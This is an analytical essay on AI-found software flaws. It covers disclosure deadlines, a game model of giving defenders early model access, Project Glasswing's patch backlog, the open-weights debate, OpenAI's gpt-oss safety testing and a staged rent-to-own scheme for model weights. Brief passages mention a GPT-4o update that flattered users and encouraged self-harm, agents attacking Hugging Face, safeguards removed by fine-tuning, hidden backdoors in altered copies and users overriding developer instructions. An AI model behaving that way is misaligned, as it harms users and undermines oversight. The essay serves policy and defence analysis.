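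For over a decade before the deadline policy, Google's researchers let developers choose when flaws were disclosed. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. By July 2025, developers had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws handled under the policy before their deadlines. Other changes over those years may have contributed to this large improvement.

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Xu explain why the best deadline for disclosing a software flaw lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy. In their model, a public body commits to keeping the flaw secret for a set time, knowing how the vendor will respond, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The vendor pays for the patch while its customers suffer most of the attacks, so without a deadline it tends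 to patch late. The best deadline gives the vendor enough time to write a patch but is short enough to make it hurry.

A deadline protects users only if attackers don't find the flaw before the patch is out. Attackers can also study a patch to learn what it fixes, so users need to install it before attackers use what they learn to build an exploit. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would name the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving the details, so that companies that build on the product can prepare for the patch.

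AI weakens these protections because it lets many people find the same flaw easily and shortens the time from patch to exploit, in some cases to hours. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for unknown flaws, since they would then attack anyway. If keeping a flaw secret no longer gives defenders much time, early access to the model that finds it might still give them a head start.

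### Differential access

Differential access is the strategy of shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. It has three versions, which become stricter as the model's capabilities become more dangerous:

| Approach | Suited to | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities | Makes the model widely available, sometimes as open weights, and helps important defenders adopt it |
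| Manage access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities | Vets users, limits functions and favours defenders whose work protects others |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk capabilities | Admits very few users, under strict vetting and constant monitoring |

The provider also has to judge how well each defender could use and protect the model, and how much damage would follow if that defender's systems failed. "Keystone" defenders score highly on both. A second group matters just as much to society but lacks the staff or money to use such a model safely. "Force multipliers" are less critical themselves but improve security for many others.

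These groups call for different schemes. A provider could give a few keystone defenders early access so that they can repair widely used software. It could let more vetted researchers write exploits under monitoring, much as OpenAI's Daybreak Red does for organisations. Startups that build security products for power or water companies might get early access and subsidies. For the most dangerous models, a government or another operator could keep the model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences at their request.

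A hospital with no security team may gain more if its software supplier gets early access to a model than if the hospital gets it. But the hospital benefits only after the supplier writes a patch and the hospital installs it.

### A race between a patch and an exploit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the argument as a game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first, like the public body in the disclosure model, but it decides when attackers get an AI model instead of when they learn of a flaw. It can release the model to both sides at once, give it to the defender *W* rounds before the attacker, or withhold it from both. The game lasts 48 rounds, each representing a week.

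The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. Each side attempts one step on one flaw per round. Shipping always succeeds, while the other steps succeed with a probability that depends on the step and on that side's model. Once the patch is out, the attacker can compare the patched program with the old one, which reveals the flaw without a separate search.

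An attack does one unit of damage per round if nobody has installed the patch, and less as more people install it. The laboratory chooses the window that maximises

*U*(*W*) = *u*(*W*) − *cW*

Here *u*(*W*) is the defender's welfare, a negative number that combines the expected damage with a small penalty for each step the defender takes, and *c* is the laboratory's loss from each round of delay. Landolt and colleagues solved the game backwards for every possible window, finding each side's best choice in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on to the start.

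### An illustration with round numbers

Equal access can favour the attacker, as a simplified race over one flaw illustrates. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that each uncertain step succeeds with probability *p* per round, so it takes 1/*p* rounds on average. The defender needs three such steps plus one round to ship a fix, an average of 3/*p* + 1 rounds. The attacker needs two such steps, an average of 2/*p* rounds.

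| *p* for the defender | *p* for the attacker | Average rounds to ship a patch | Average rounds to build an exploit | Chance that the exploit comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 16 | 10 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 4 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 7 | 10 | 33% |

Giving both sides the better model cuts the attacker's average lead from six rounds to three, but the attacker wins more often because the defender's extra steps matter more when the race involves less luck. Giving the better model only to the defender puts the patch three rounds ahead of the exploit on average, though the exploit still comes first in a third of races.

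The most important omission from this illustration is how slowly users install patches. Landolt and colleagues took an industry average of 63 days to fix a known flaw and assumed that installation rises steadily from zero to full coverage over nine rounds, which AI does not speed up in their model. On that assumption, the average exploit in the last row of the table would arrive when only a third of systems had the patch, six rounds before full protection. The illustration also leaves out attackers who learn from the patch itself, and it treats each flaw separately even though real defenders must choose which of many to fix.

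### What the full model found

Because nobody can directly observe the chance that a model will help someone write a working exploit in a given week, Landolt and colleagues had a panel of language models estimate it. The panel consisted of five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different security expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. It used benchmark results and the developers' own reports to estimate the chance for five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

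When the attacker and defender had the same model, upgrading both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but barely changed the defender's welfare, which went from −13.79 to −13.22. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had the older Claude Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare improved to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26. Landolt and colleagues conclude that welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities and hardly at all on the level they share.

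They attribute this to the defender's longer list of steps, but it also depends on the panel's estimates. Under those estimates and the illustration's average waiting times, a defender with GPT-4o would ship a patch after about 35 rounds, and an attacker with the same model would need 39. With Mythos Preview on both sides, the defender needs 10 rounds and the attacker 7. The defender falls behind because the panel judged that the chance of writing an exploit had risen more than sixfold, from 0.04 to 0.26, while the chance of testing a patch successfully had only tripled. If AI has helped defenders more than the panel thought, equal access would look better.

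The panel members disagreed with one another, so Landolt and colleagues drew 150 sets of probabilities from the range of their estimates for each new model. They then checked which release policy was best for the laboratory. These results are for a single flaw:

| New model, for the defender first | Attacker's model in the meantime | Draws in which early access was best | Median window, in rounds | Average fall in attack frequency |
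|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | GPT-4o | 87% | 25 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenAI o4-mini | 85% | 19 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 11 | 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 12 | 23% |

Early access was thus the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws. That range is not its chance of working in practice, because the draws varied the estimates of capability but kept the rules of the game and the cost of delay fixed. Also, the panel members were copies of one model and probably shared its mistakes, so their disagreement may understate the real uncertainty.

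The length of the window is even less certain. For Mythos Preview, the best window was 12 rounds (84 days) with one flaw and 24 rounds (168 days) with two. The game becomes too large to solve with more than three flaws, while a real programme may deal with thousands. The result also depends on a delay cost of 0.05 per round, which Landolt and colleagues chose from the range where the laboratory faces a trade-off. They present the window length as support for a strategy and warn against treating it as a precise duration.

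The game relies on three other simplifications that keep it solvable. Both sides see everything the other does, which makes the defender look more effective than it would be in practice. The attacker cares only about doing damage and ignores its own costs, so the resulting harm is a worst case. The game covers only one new AI model at a time.

Two further assumptions may make early access look better than it is. The first is that the attacker gets no comparable model during the window, through a leak or from a rival. The second is that the laboratory gives full weight to the defender's welfare when it chooses a date. A company under commercial pressure may care less about damage to strangers, and Landolt and colleagues accept that it could choose too short a window.

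### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried giving defenders access to Mythos Preview first. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available.

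Partners could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

At first partners had to keep their findings inside the programme, a restriction that Tech Brew reported they had asked for. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in May that Anthropic now let them share findings, tools and code with outsiders, provided they followed the norms of responsible disclosure. The change matters because other companies can use a partner's findings to protect themselves only if they hear about them.

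On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need access to the best tools, far more than the roughly 200 members of the enlarged programme.

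The 168-day head start suggested by the game would have lasted until 22 September, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June. In the game, attackers either have the new model or don't, whereas Fable's filters let Anthropic release a model to everyone while limiting high-risk security work to vetted users. Landolt and colleagues leave this kind of partial access to future work.

### Where the fixes came quickly

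The clearest success is Firefox. Its maker, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, a figure for which Landolt and colleagues cite a Mozilla post. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (22 May 2026) says this is more than ten times the number Mozilla had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla fixed all 271 before the model's public release, as the theory of a head start requires.

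Mozilla could act on its findings because it controls Firefox's code and employs people to fix it. The same update reports that business customers used Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public. Anthropic doesn't say how serious those flaws were, so the figure can't be compared directly with Mozilla's. Still, it suggests that defenders who control their code can fix many flaws without exclusive access to a model.

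The partners' combined total is harder to assess. In May, Anthropic said they had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. One partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic didn't say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total. It withheld most details because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but without those details outsiders can't check the number found.

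### The backlog in open-source software

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and publishes running totals on a dashboard. Citing the dashboard, Coopersmith (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 that they had patched.

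The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Anthropic had offered three explanations for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day deadline, some maintainers patched without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first explanation no longer applies to the flaws reported by 22 May, because their deadlines had all passed by late August. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) listed 629 patches on 2 November, which could account for at most 39% of those flaws. Project Zero's patch rate was 95.5%, but its own researchers had investigated the flaws it reported, whereas many of Anthropic's early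 reports had gone out unvetted.

The November dashboard shows where findings pile up:

| Stage | Number on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reviewed candidates that the firms confirmed as real flaws | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Findings reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
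| Total reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that no one has checked yet. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but most of the reports that maintainers received had not gone through that review. The figures also include flaws that other Claude models found, so they do not measure the effect of restricted access alone.

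Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers received 3,491 more reports and patched 532 more flaws, or more than six new reports for every new patch. This fits a result from the game, in which the defender's chances of writing and testing a patch influenced both attack success and welfare more than any other probability Landolt and colleagues tested. A head start used mainly to find flaws therefore misses the step that would help most. Anthropic has recognised the problem and said in June that it would shift its support towards disclosing flaws and fixing and deploying patches.

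### What outsiders could count

The security company VulnCheck has tracked Anthropic's Glasswing programme since April. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) brought that figure to a wider audience.

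The 217 is probably too low as a total, because Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, according to VulnCheck. VulnCheck found just 15 more fixes in the ledger between 8 September and 2 November. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's total rose by 208, from the 421 that VulnCheck recorded in September to 629. But the higher figure is Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot verify all of it while the details of many flaws remain secret. Each of the ledger's 7,349 entries carries a cryptographic fingerprint of a finding, which will let outsiders check later whether Anthropic changed its account after publishing the fingerprint.

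VulnCheck also found 442 published vulnerability records that it could attribute to Anthropic, and evidence that attackers had exploited two of those flaws. It takes the low number of exploited flaws as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which is what a head start should achieve.

The quality of the reports varies too. VulnCheck examined 34 published reports that Anthropic's newer scanning service for open-source projects had produced about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had not yet decided on the other nine. One project is a small sample, but each mistaken report takes time that maintainers could spend on real flaws.

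The ledger also listed more than 1,600 duplicates by November, up from two in September. VulnCheck thinks other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. If so, that is good for users but also worrying, because attackers can rediscover a flaw as easily as defenders can.

### Firefox again, and Linux

OpenAI made similar claims for GPT-6 Cyber at its launch on 5 November. According to CNA, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla had begun releasing fixes, but CNA did not say how many. OpenAI also claimed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. It had sent maintainers 304 critical Linux findings with proposed patches.

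| Work | Found | Reported to those who can fix it | Patched | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, to 22 May | More than 10,000 high or critical flaws | No total published | No total published | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 2 November | 37,966 candidates, of which reviewers had confirmed 6,009 | 5,087 | 629, or 217 marked as fixed in the ledger | Anthropic; VulnCheck counted the 217 |
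| Firefox with Mythos Preview | 271 flaws | Mozilla found them itself | 271 | Mozilla, also reported by Anthropic |
| Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber | 81 high-severity flaws | Mozilla had assessed all 81 | Fixes under way, no total | OpenAI; Mozilla rated the severity |
| Linux with GPT-6 Cyber | Exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them unknown | 304 critical findings | No total published | OpenAI |

An exploit proves that a flaw is real, but users aren't protected until someone patches it. By sending proposed patches with its Linux findings, OpenAI should save maintainers some work, though they still have to check each patch.

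The second batch of Firefox flaws also suggests that a single head start may not be enough. Mozilla had already fixed 271 flaws with the help of one restricted model, and another model found 81 serious ones about half a year later. Some may have been in new code, and others may have been too difficult for the earlier model to find. In either case, defenders would need early access to each major model and enough people to fix the flaws it finds before the next model arrives.

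Maintainers will also have less time to fix each flaw. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic will aim to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and others after 45, if it reports them on or after 1 January 2027. It will publish sooner if a patch comes out, but will generally wait another 30 days before giving full technical details. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic says it will contact a project and try to agree on a manageable pace before sending it a large number of reports. The shorter deadlines make sense if attackers can now find the same flaws quickly, but they will put more pressure on volunteers who had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

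## The case for putting the weights in users' hands

A defender with early access to a model still depends on the company that granted it. Supporters of open weights think people should be able to hold, inspect and alter the models they rely on without asking permission. Scott Alexander treats this as a question of property in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a summer 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. In his view, a company lets people use its hosted model temporarily and on its own terms, and users can truly own an AI only if its weights are open. He thinks that if AI becomes central to the economy, open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

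Ben Brooks had made a similar comparison a year earlier in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He saw American companies settling into publishing weaker models and keeping their strongest ones closed. OpenAI had published gpt-oss, its first open language model in years, two days before it launched the stronger, closed GPT-5. Meta, long a champion of open models, had delayed its largest one and cited "novel safety concerns". Brooks feared "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses must rent essential tools from a handful of firms.

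Meta's next open model, Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, is much smaller than the leading models, according to The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. But Chinese companies have released open models, such as Kimi K3, that rival the top American systems.

### What a copy gives its holder

The most concrete benefit is privacy. A provider can promise not to keep or read what users send, but Brooks calls such promises "parchment guarantees". If the model runs on the user's own machine, the data never reaches the provider. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) gives a similar reason for publishing gpt-oss: some institutions cannot send data abroad or use an outside cloud service. Users who run an open model through a hosting company lose much of this benefit, because the host handles their requests.

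Local control also lets people who know a field adapt a model to it. By August 2025, developers had shared about 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Brooks thinks the people who deploy a model know better than researchers at a large technology company what their work requires. Hugging Face found this to be true in July 2026, when it needed a model that would help it respond to an attack.

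An independent auditor with the weights can look for hidden faults, such as a tendency to put backdoors in code, before anyone relies on the model. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that DeepSeek R1’s release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. But the weights do not reveal the training data. AI Central’s *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* describes this as a constraint for healthcare, finance and defence, where firms may need a full audit.

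Open weights also encourage competition, because any company with servers can host the model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* observes that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Customers depend less on one company's decisions, since they can switch hosts or run their own copy, which no provider can change or retire.

On 24 July 2026, about 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter defending open models. It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed although they offer mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Some signatories would profit from open weights. Nvidia, for example, sells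 the chips that people need to run their own copies.

### Who has to produce the evidence

Brooks accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one, and that it may be impossible to withdraw if a dangerous capability comes to light later. But he disagrees with those who favor restrictions about who has to produce the evidence. He thinks a risk assessment should cover the probability of harm, its severity, and how much confidence the estimates deserve. In his view, governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only when they have confident estimates, as they would with speech or electricity.

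In 2025 he thought nobody had such estimates for open models. He cited that year's International AI Safety Report, which found that experts disagreed widely about the chance of losing control of AI and that AI's effect on the balance between cyberattackers and defenders was unclear.

He also argues that the provider's safeguards need not be the only protection against misuse. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can fix flaws, and laboratories that make DNA can control dangerous orders, whichever model a criminal has used. If further rules prove necessary, he would accept requiring frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before releasing a model, share the findings with government institutes, and document their reasons for the release.

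Brooks's premise that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages is now hard to defend for cybersecurity. Mythos Preview has helped Mozilla find 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and an attacker could use the same skill. However, the attack on Hugging Face supports his case for open weights, because the agents responsible came from OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models closed, and an open model helped with the defence.

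### No recall

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can undo a release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss, whose weights it has published. Hosting companies can make a published model much less accessible by no longer offering it, but the maker cannot recall, monitor or patch existing copies, and anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards cheaply.

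Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. This provides the evidence Brooks demands in at least one area, but it doesn't establish how dangerous open language models are.

Alexander takes the risk of misuse seriously but would still wait before restricting open models. He expects criminals to use them for hacking, perhaps causing billions of dollars in damage, after which governments would ban the models. He also thinks AI would make small biological attacks somewhat deadlier before it made catastrophic ones possible, which would give governments a warning. He acknowledges that such attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so the warning might not come in time. Even if it did, a ban on new releases could not remove the copies already on people's computers.

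### The risk that a release adds

Defenders of open weights reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. If an equally capable model is already available to download, withholding a new one inconveniences honest users and stops few attackers. OpenAI reasoned this way in 2019 about the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which many others could have matched. On this view, it matters less that a released model can't be recalled, because no one could control access to its capabilities even before the release.

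However, small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test. The best open model scores 60, and developers may publish any model that beats the current best by no more than 5 points. After four releases that each add 5 points, the best open model scores 80. Every developer has followed the rule and can truthfully claim to have added little. A rule that also barred any model scoring 80 or more would have stopped the fourth release.

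*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, warns of this problem and advises developers to consider absolute risk as well.

An estimate of marginal risk can also be wrong, and a provider cannot withdraw weights it has published. This is a reason to demand confident evidence from those who want to publish weights, whereas Brooks demands it from those who want to restrict access.

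### Openness set by tested safety

*Beyond the Binary* places the burden of proof on the developer. Bengüsu Özcan and two colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels argue that demonstrated safety should determine how open a model is, whatever the developer's principles or commercial interests. They describe four levels of access:

| Access | Which models | What users receive |
|---|---|---|
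| Open download | Most models, if a credible assessment finds the risk low | The weights, for anyone |
| Download for vetted researchers | Frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value | The weights, under security conditions |
| Sandbox | Models that researchers can study usefully without holding the weights | Use of the model in a controlled environment |
| No release | Models too dangerous for any of these arrangements | Nothing |

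The vetted tier follows the example of medical databases such as UK Biobank, which shares its data only with approved researchers. But the tier relies on every researcher who receives the weights to keep them secure, because a single leak could make the model permanently available to everyone.

To place a model in a tier, evaluators would test what it can do in specific threat scenarios, such as a cyberattack or an attempt to make a chemical weapon. They could then assess a safety case, a structured argument that links precise safety claims to evidence. Government AI safety institutes would lead in setting the risk thresholds. *Beyond the Binary* gives no numbers for them, so nobody can yet use it to decide whether a particular model should be open.

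Developers would have to do four things under the proposal:

- assess each model against current risk standards before releasing it;
- prepare a plan for staged release in case a model exceeds a threshold;
- pay for the vetting, monitoring and computing that restricted access needs;
- invest in safeguards that are harder to remove from the weights.

Özcan and her colleagues also want developers to help people use existing open models instead of releasing ever stronger ones for the sake of openness.

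Governments would support common testing standards and could pair their safety institutes with security agencies, so that evaluators can use classified information. They would also set up teams to track and respond to AI incidents, and tighten controls on sensitive biological data, laboratory equipment and precursor materials. These last measures resemble Brooks's defences outside the model, but *Beyond the Binary* proposes them in addition to limits on release, while Brooks hopes they will make most of those limits unnecessary.

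Both sides can accept testing before release, but if the tests are inconclusive, Brooks would allow publication and *Beyond the Binary* would not.

The US government has chosen less testing than either proposal allows for. On 4 August 2026, the White House told AI companies that its new voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

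### How OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss in mid-July 2025. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch to allow more safety tests, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted by Gizmodo. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes a post in which his colleague Aidan Clark made the same point: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI published two sizes of the model on 5 August, under a licence that lets people alter them.

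OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the answers to three questions about the larger version:

| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Does the model, as released, reach the "High" risk level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement? | No, in all three areas |
| Could an attacker raise it to "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity by fine-tuning it? | No, even with OpenAI's own training methods |
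| Would its release significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models? | No, because other open models came close on most tests |

In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. To answer the second question, OpenAI altered copies of gpt-oss the way a skilled attacker might with millions of dollars' worth of computing power. It then compared them with o3, a closed model it had rated below "High".

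The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3. It scored below o3 in cybersecurity, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss did not reach "High".

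The answer to the third question depended partly on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. During the tests, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI found competitive with the altered gpt-oss. If OpenAI had decided before those releases, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's approach for relying on a "moving target".

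OpenAI did not alter the rival models for the comparison, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. But even before OpenAI altered gpt-oss, it outperformed the rivals on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. Wallace and colleagues also warn that their training data was limited and that most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks.

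Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the highly urgent ones. OpenAI kept the decision about whether to publish.

By March 2026, people were downloading the larger model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, according to Casper and colleagues. Özcan and colleagues report that there are hundreds of versions without safeguards. Their existence does not show that the decision was wrong, because OpenAI expected people to make such versions and tested altered copies for that reason. But if the tests missed something, OpenAI cannot find out by monitoring use, which it could do with a hosted model. OpenAI's caution also did not become the standard, as DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of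 similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss offers little support for publishing much stronger models. OpenAI judged the release acceptable partly because gpt-oss stayed below the "High" level, but by November 2026 the company had rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the level above "High".

### What the user gains and takes on

A clinic could run gpt-oss-120b on its own machine to help staff summarise patient records. The patient data could stay on that machine, and no provider could change the model without the clinic's consent. The model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip because OpenAI rounded most of its weights to about 4 bits each. It scored almost as well as o3 on OpenAI's test of realistic health conversations.

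The clinic also has to run its own filters and monitoring, which a provider would handle for a hosted model. OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning to look safe, so that developers could monitor it for misbehaviour, and warns them not to show it to users unfiltered. Users can also override a developer's instructions more easily than with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. In one test, gpt-oss-120b resisted 78% of such attempts and o4-mini resisted 92%.

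| | What the user gains | What the user takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The power to decide who uses the copy, for what and for how long, and to inspect and alter it | The need for hardware and skill, or for a host that can refuse service |
| Safety maintenance | Freedom to choose safeguards and to reject unwanted changes | Filters, monitoring, repairs, and new tests after each alteration |
| Risk | More privacy, and protection from a provider's price rises, refusals and closures | Exposure to the copy's faults, including any that the user or an earlier holder introduced |

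If the clinic downloads a version that a stranger has altered, it may also get a hidden backdoor. Casper and colleagues add that it is harder to establish who is accountable for harm when many people have modified a model. People outside the clinic bear some of the risk too, because anyone can misuse another copy of the weights, and neither the clinic nor OpenAI can take that copy away.

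## The case for ownership that comes later

A provider that publishes a model's weights gives everyone a lasting copy on the same day. Under deferred ownership, a user would earn that copy, or other lasting rights, by meeting agreed conditions. Nobody seems to have published a full proposal of this kind for a frontier AI model, under the name rent-to-own or any other. Anyone judging the idea therefore has to piece it together from older contracts for machines, houses and roads, and from the closest things AI and software companies already do.

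### Machines, houses and roads

Hire purchase began in Britain in the 19th century, for customers who could not afford to pay for something expensive all at once. The customer pays a deposit, takes the goods and pays the rest in instalments with interest. The seller keeps legal ownership until the customer makes the last payment. If the customer stops paying, the seller can take the goods back.

Suppose a workshop gets a £10,000 machine for a £2,500 deposit and 24 monthly payments of £350, or £10,900 in all. If it stops paying halfway through, it has paid £6,700 and still owes £4,200. The seller can repossess the machine and sell it second-hand for perhaps £5,000, which covers the debt. This security lets the seller accept customers who have little cash. The workshop accepts the extra £900 because it can earn money with the machine from the first day.

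Each payment also gives the buyer a larger stake. Once a consumer has paid a third of the price, British law protects that stake by requiring the seller to get a court order before taking the goods back. In one form of hire purchase used by Islamic banks, the bank and the customer own the goods jointly until the last instalment.

In rent-to-own housing, a tenant typically pays a fee for the right to buy the house later, plus a higher rent, part of which counts towards the price. The seller gets a tenant with a reason to look after the house, and the tenant gets time to save or repair a poor credit record. But a tenant who misses payments, or cannot get a mortgage at the end, often loses both the house and the extra money. The seller can then sign up another tenant on the same terms, and so may earn more when tenants fail to buy.

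Governments use build-operate-transfer contracts for assets such as toll roads and power stations. For a toll road, a company pays for construction, builds the road and collects the tolls for a fixed period, often decades, before handing it over to the government. The government gets a road without borrowing the money. The company gets years of income, and has a reason to build well because it will pay for repairs. That reason weakens near the end of the period, so contracts usually specify the condition the road must be in at handover.

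A toll-road company keeps running the road until the transfer, while a hire-purchase customer holds the goods before owning them. A scheme for an AI model could use both arrangements in turn, with the provider running the model at first and the user later holding a copy it does not yet own.

### A transfer in three stages

Imagine an electricity network operator that wants a model to plan repairs and look for flaws in its control software. It worries about losing access during an emergency. The provider worries about what would happen if the weights leaked. They could agree on the following contract, in which the periods are only illustrative:

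| Stage | What the operator can do | What the provider can still do | What the operator must show to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use, year 1 | Query the model on the provider's computers | Monitor, limit, patch and revoke | Good security and a clean record of use |
| Licensed copy, years 2 and 3 | Run a copy on its own machines, and fine-tune it with approval | Inspect logs, send patches and end the licence | A passed theft test, honest incident reports and safe results from its altered model |
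| Lasting rights, from year 4 | Keep, use and modify the copy for good, but not pass it on | Sue if the operator breaks the remaining terms | Nothing further |

Before each step, an outside security team would try to steal the weights from the operator's machines. Evaluators would also test the safeguards on the operator's fine-tuned version of the model.

The incident record needs more careful drafting, because operators would have a reason to hide incidents if every one counted against them. The contract should therefore reward prompt reporting and repair, and the operator should fail only for concealment or serious negligence.

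The parties must also decide what happens if the operator does everything right but the model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought. Hire purchase is little help here, because a seller cannot normally keep a paid-for machine on the ground that machines of that type have become too powerful. A fair contract might let the provider refuse the transfer on safety grounds but require it to refund part of the fees or supply a safer model on the same terms.

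Without such a penalty, the provider would face the same temptation as the rent-to-own seller. It could collect higher fees from customers who hope to own a copy, then set tests that nobody passes. Committing to the tests in advance and giving an outside examiner the final decision would make this harder.

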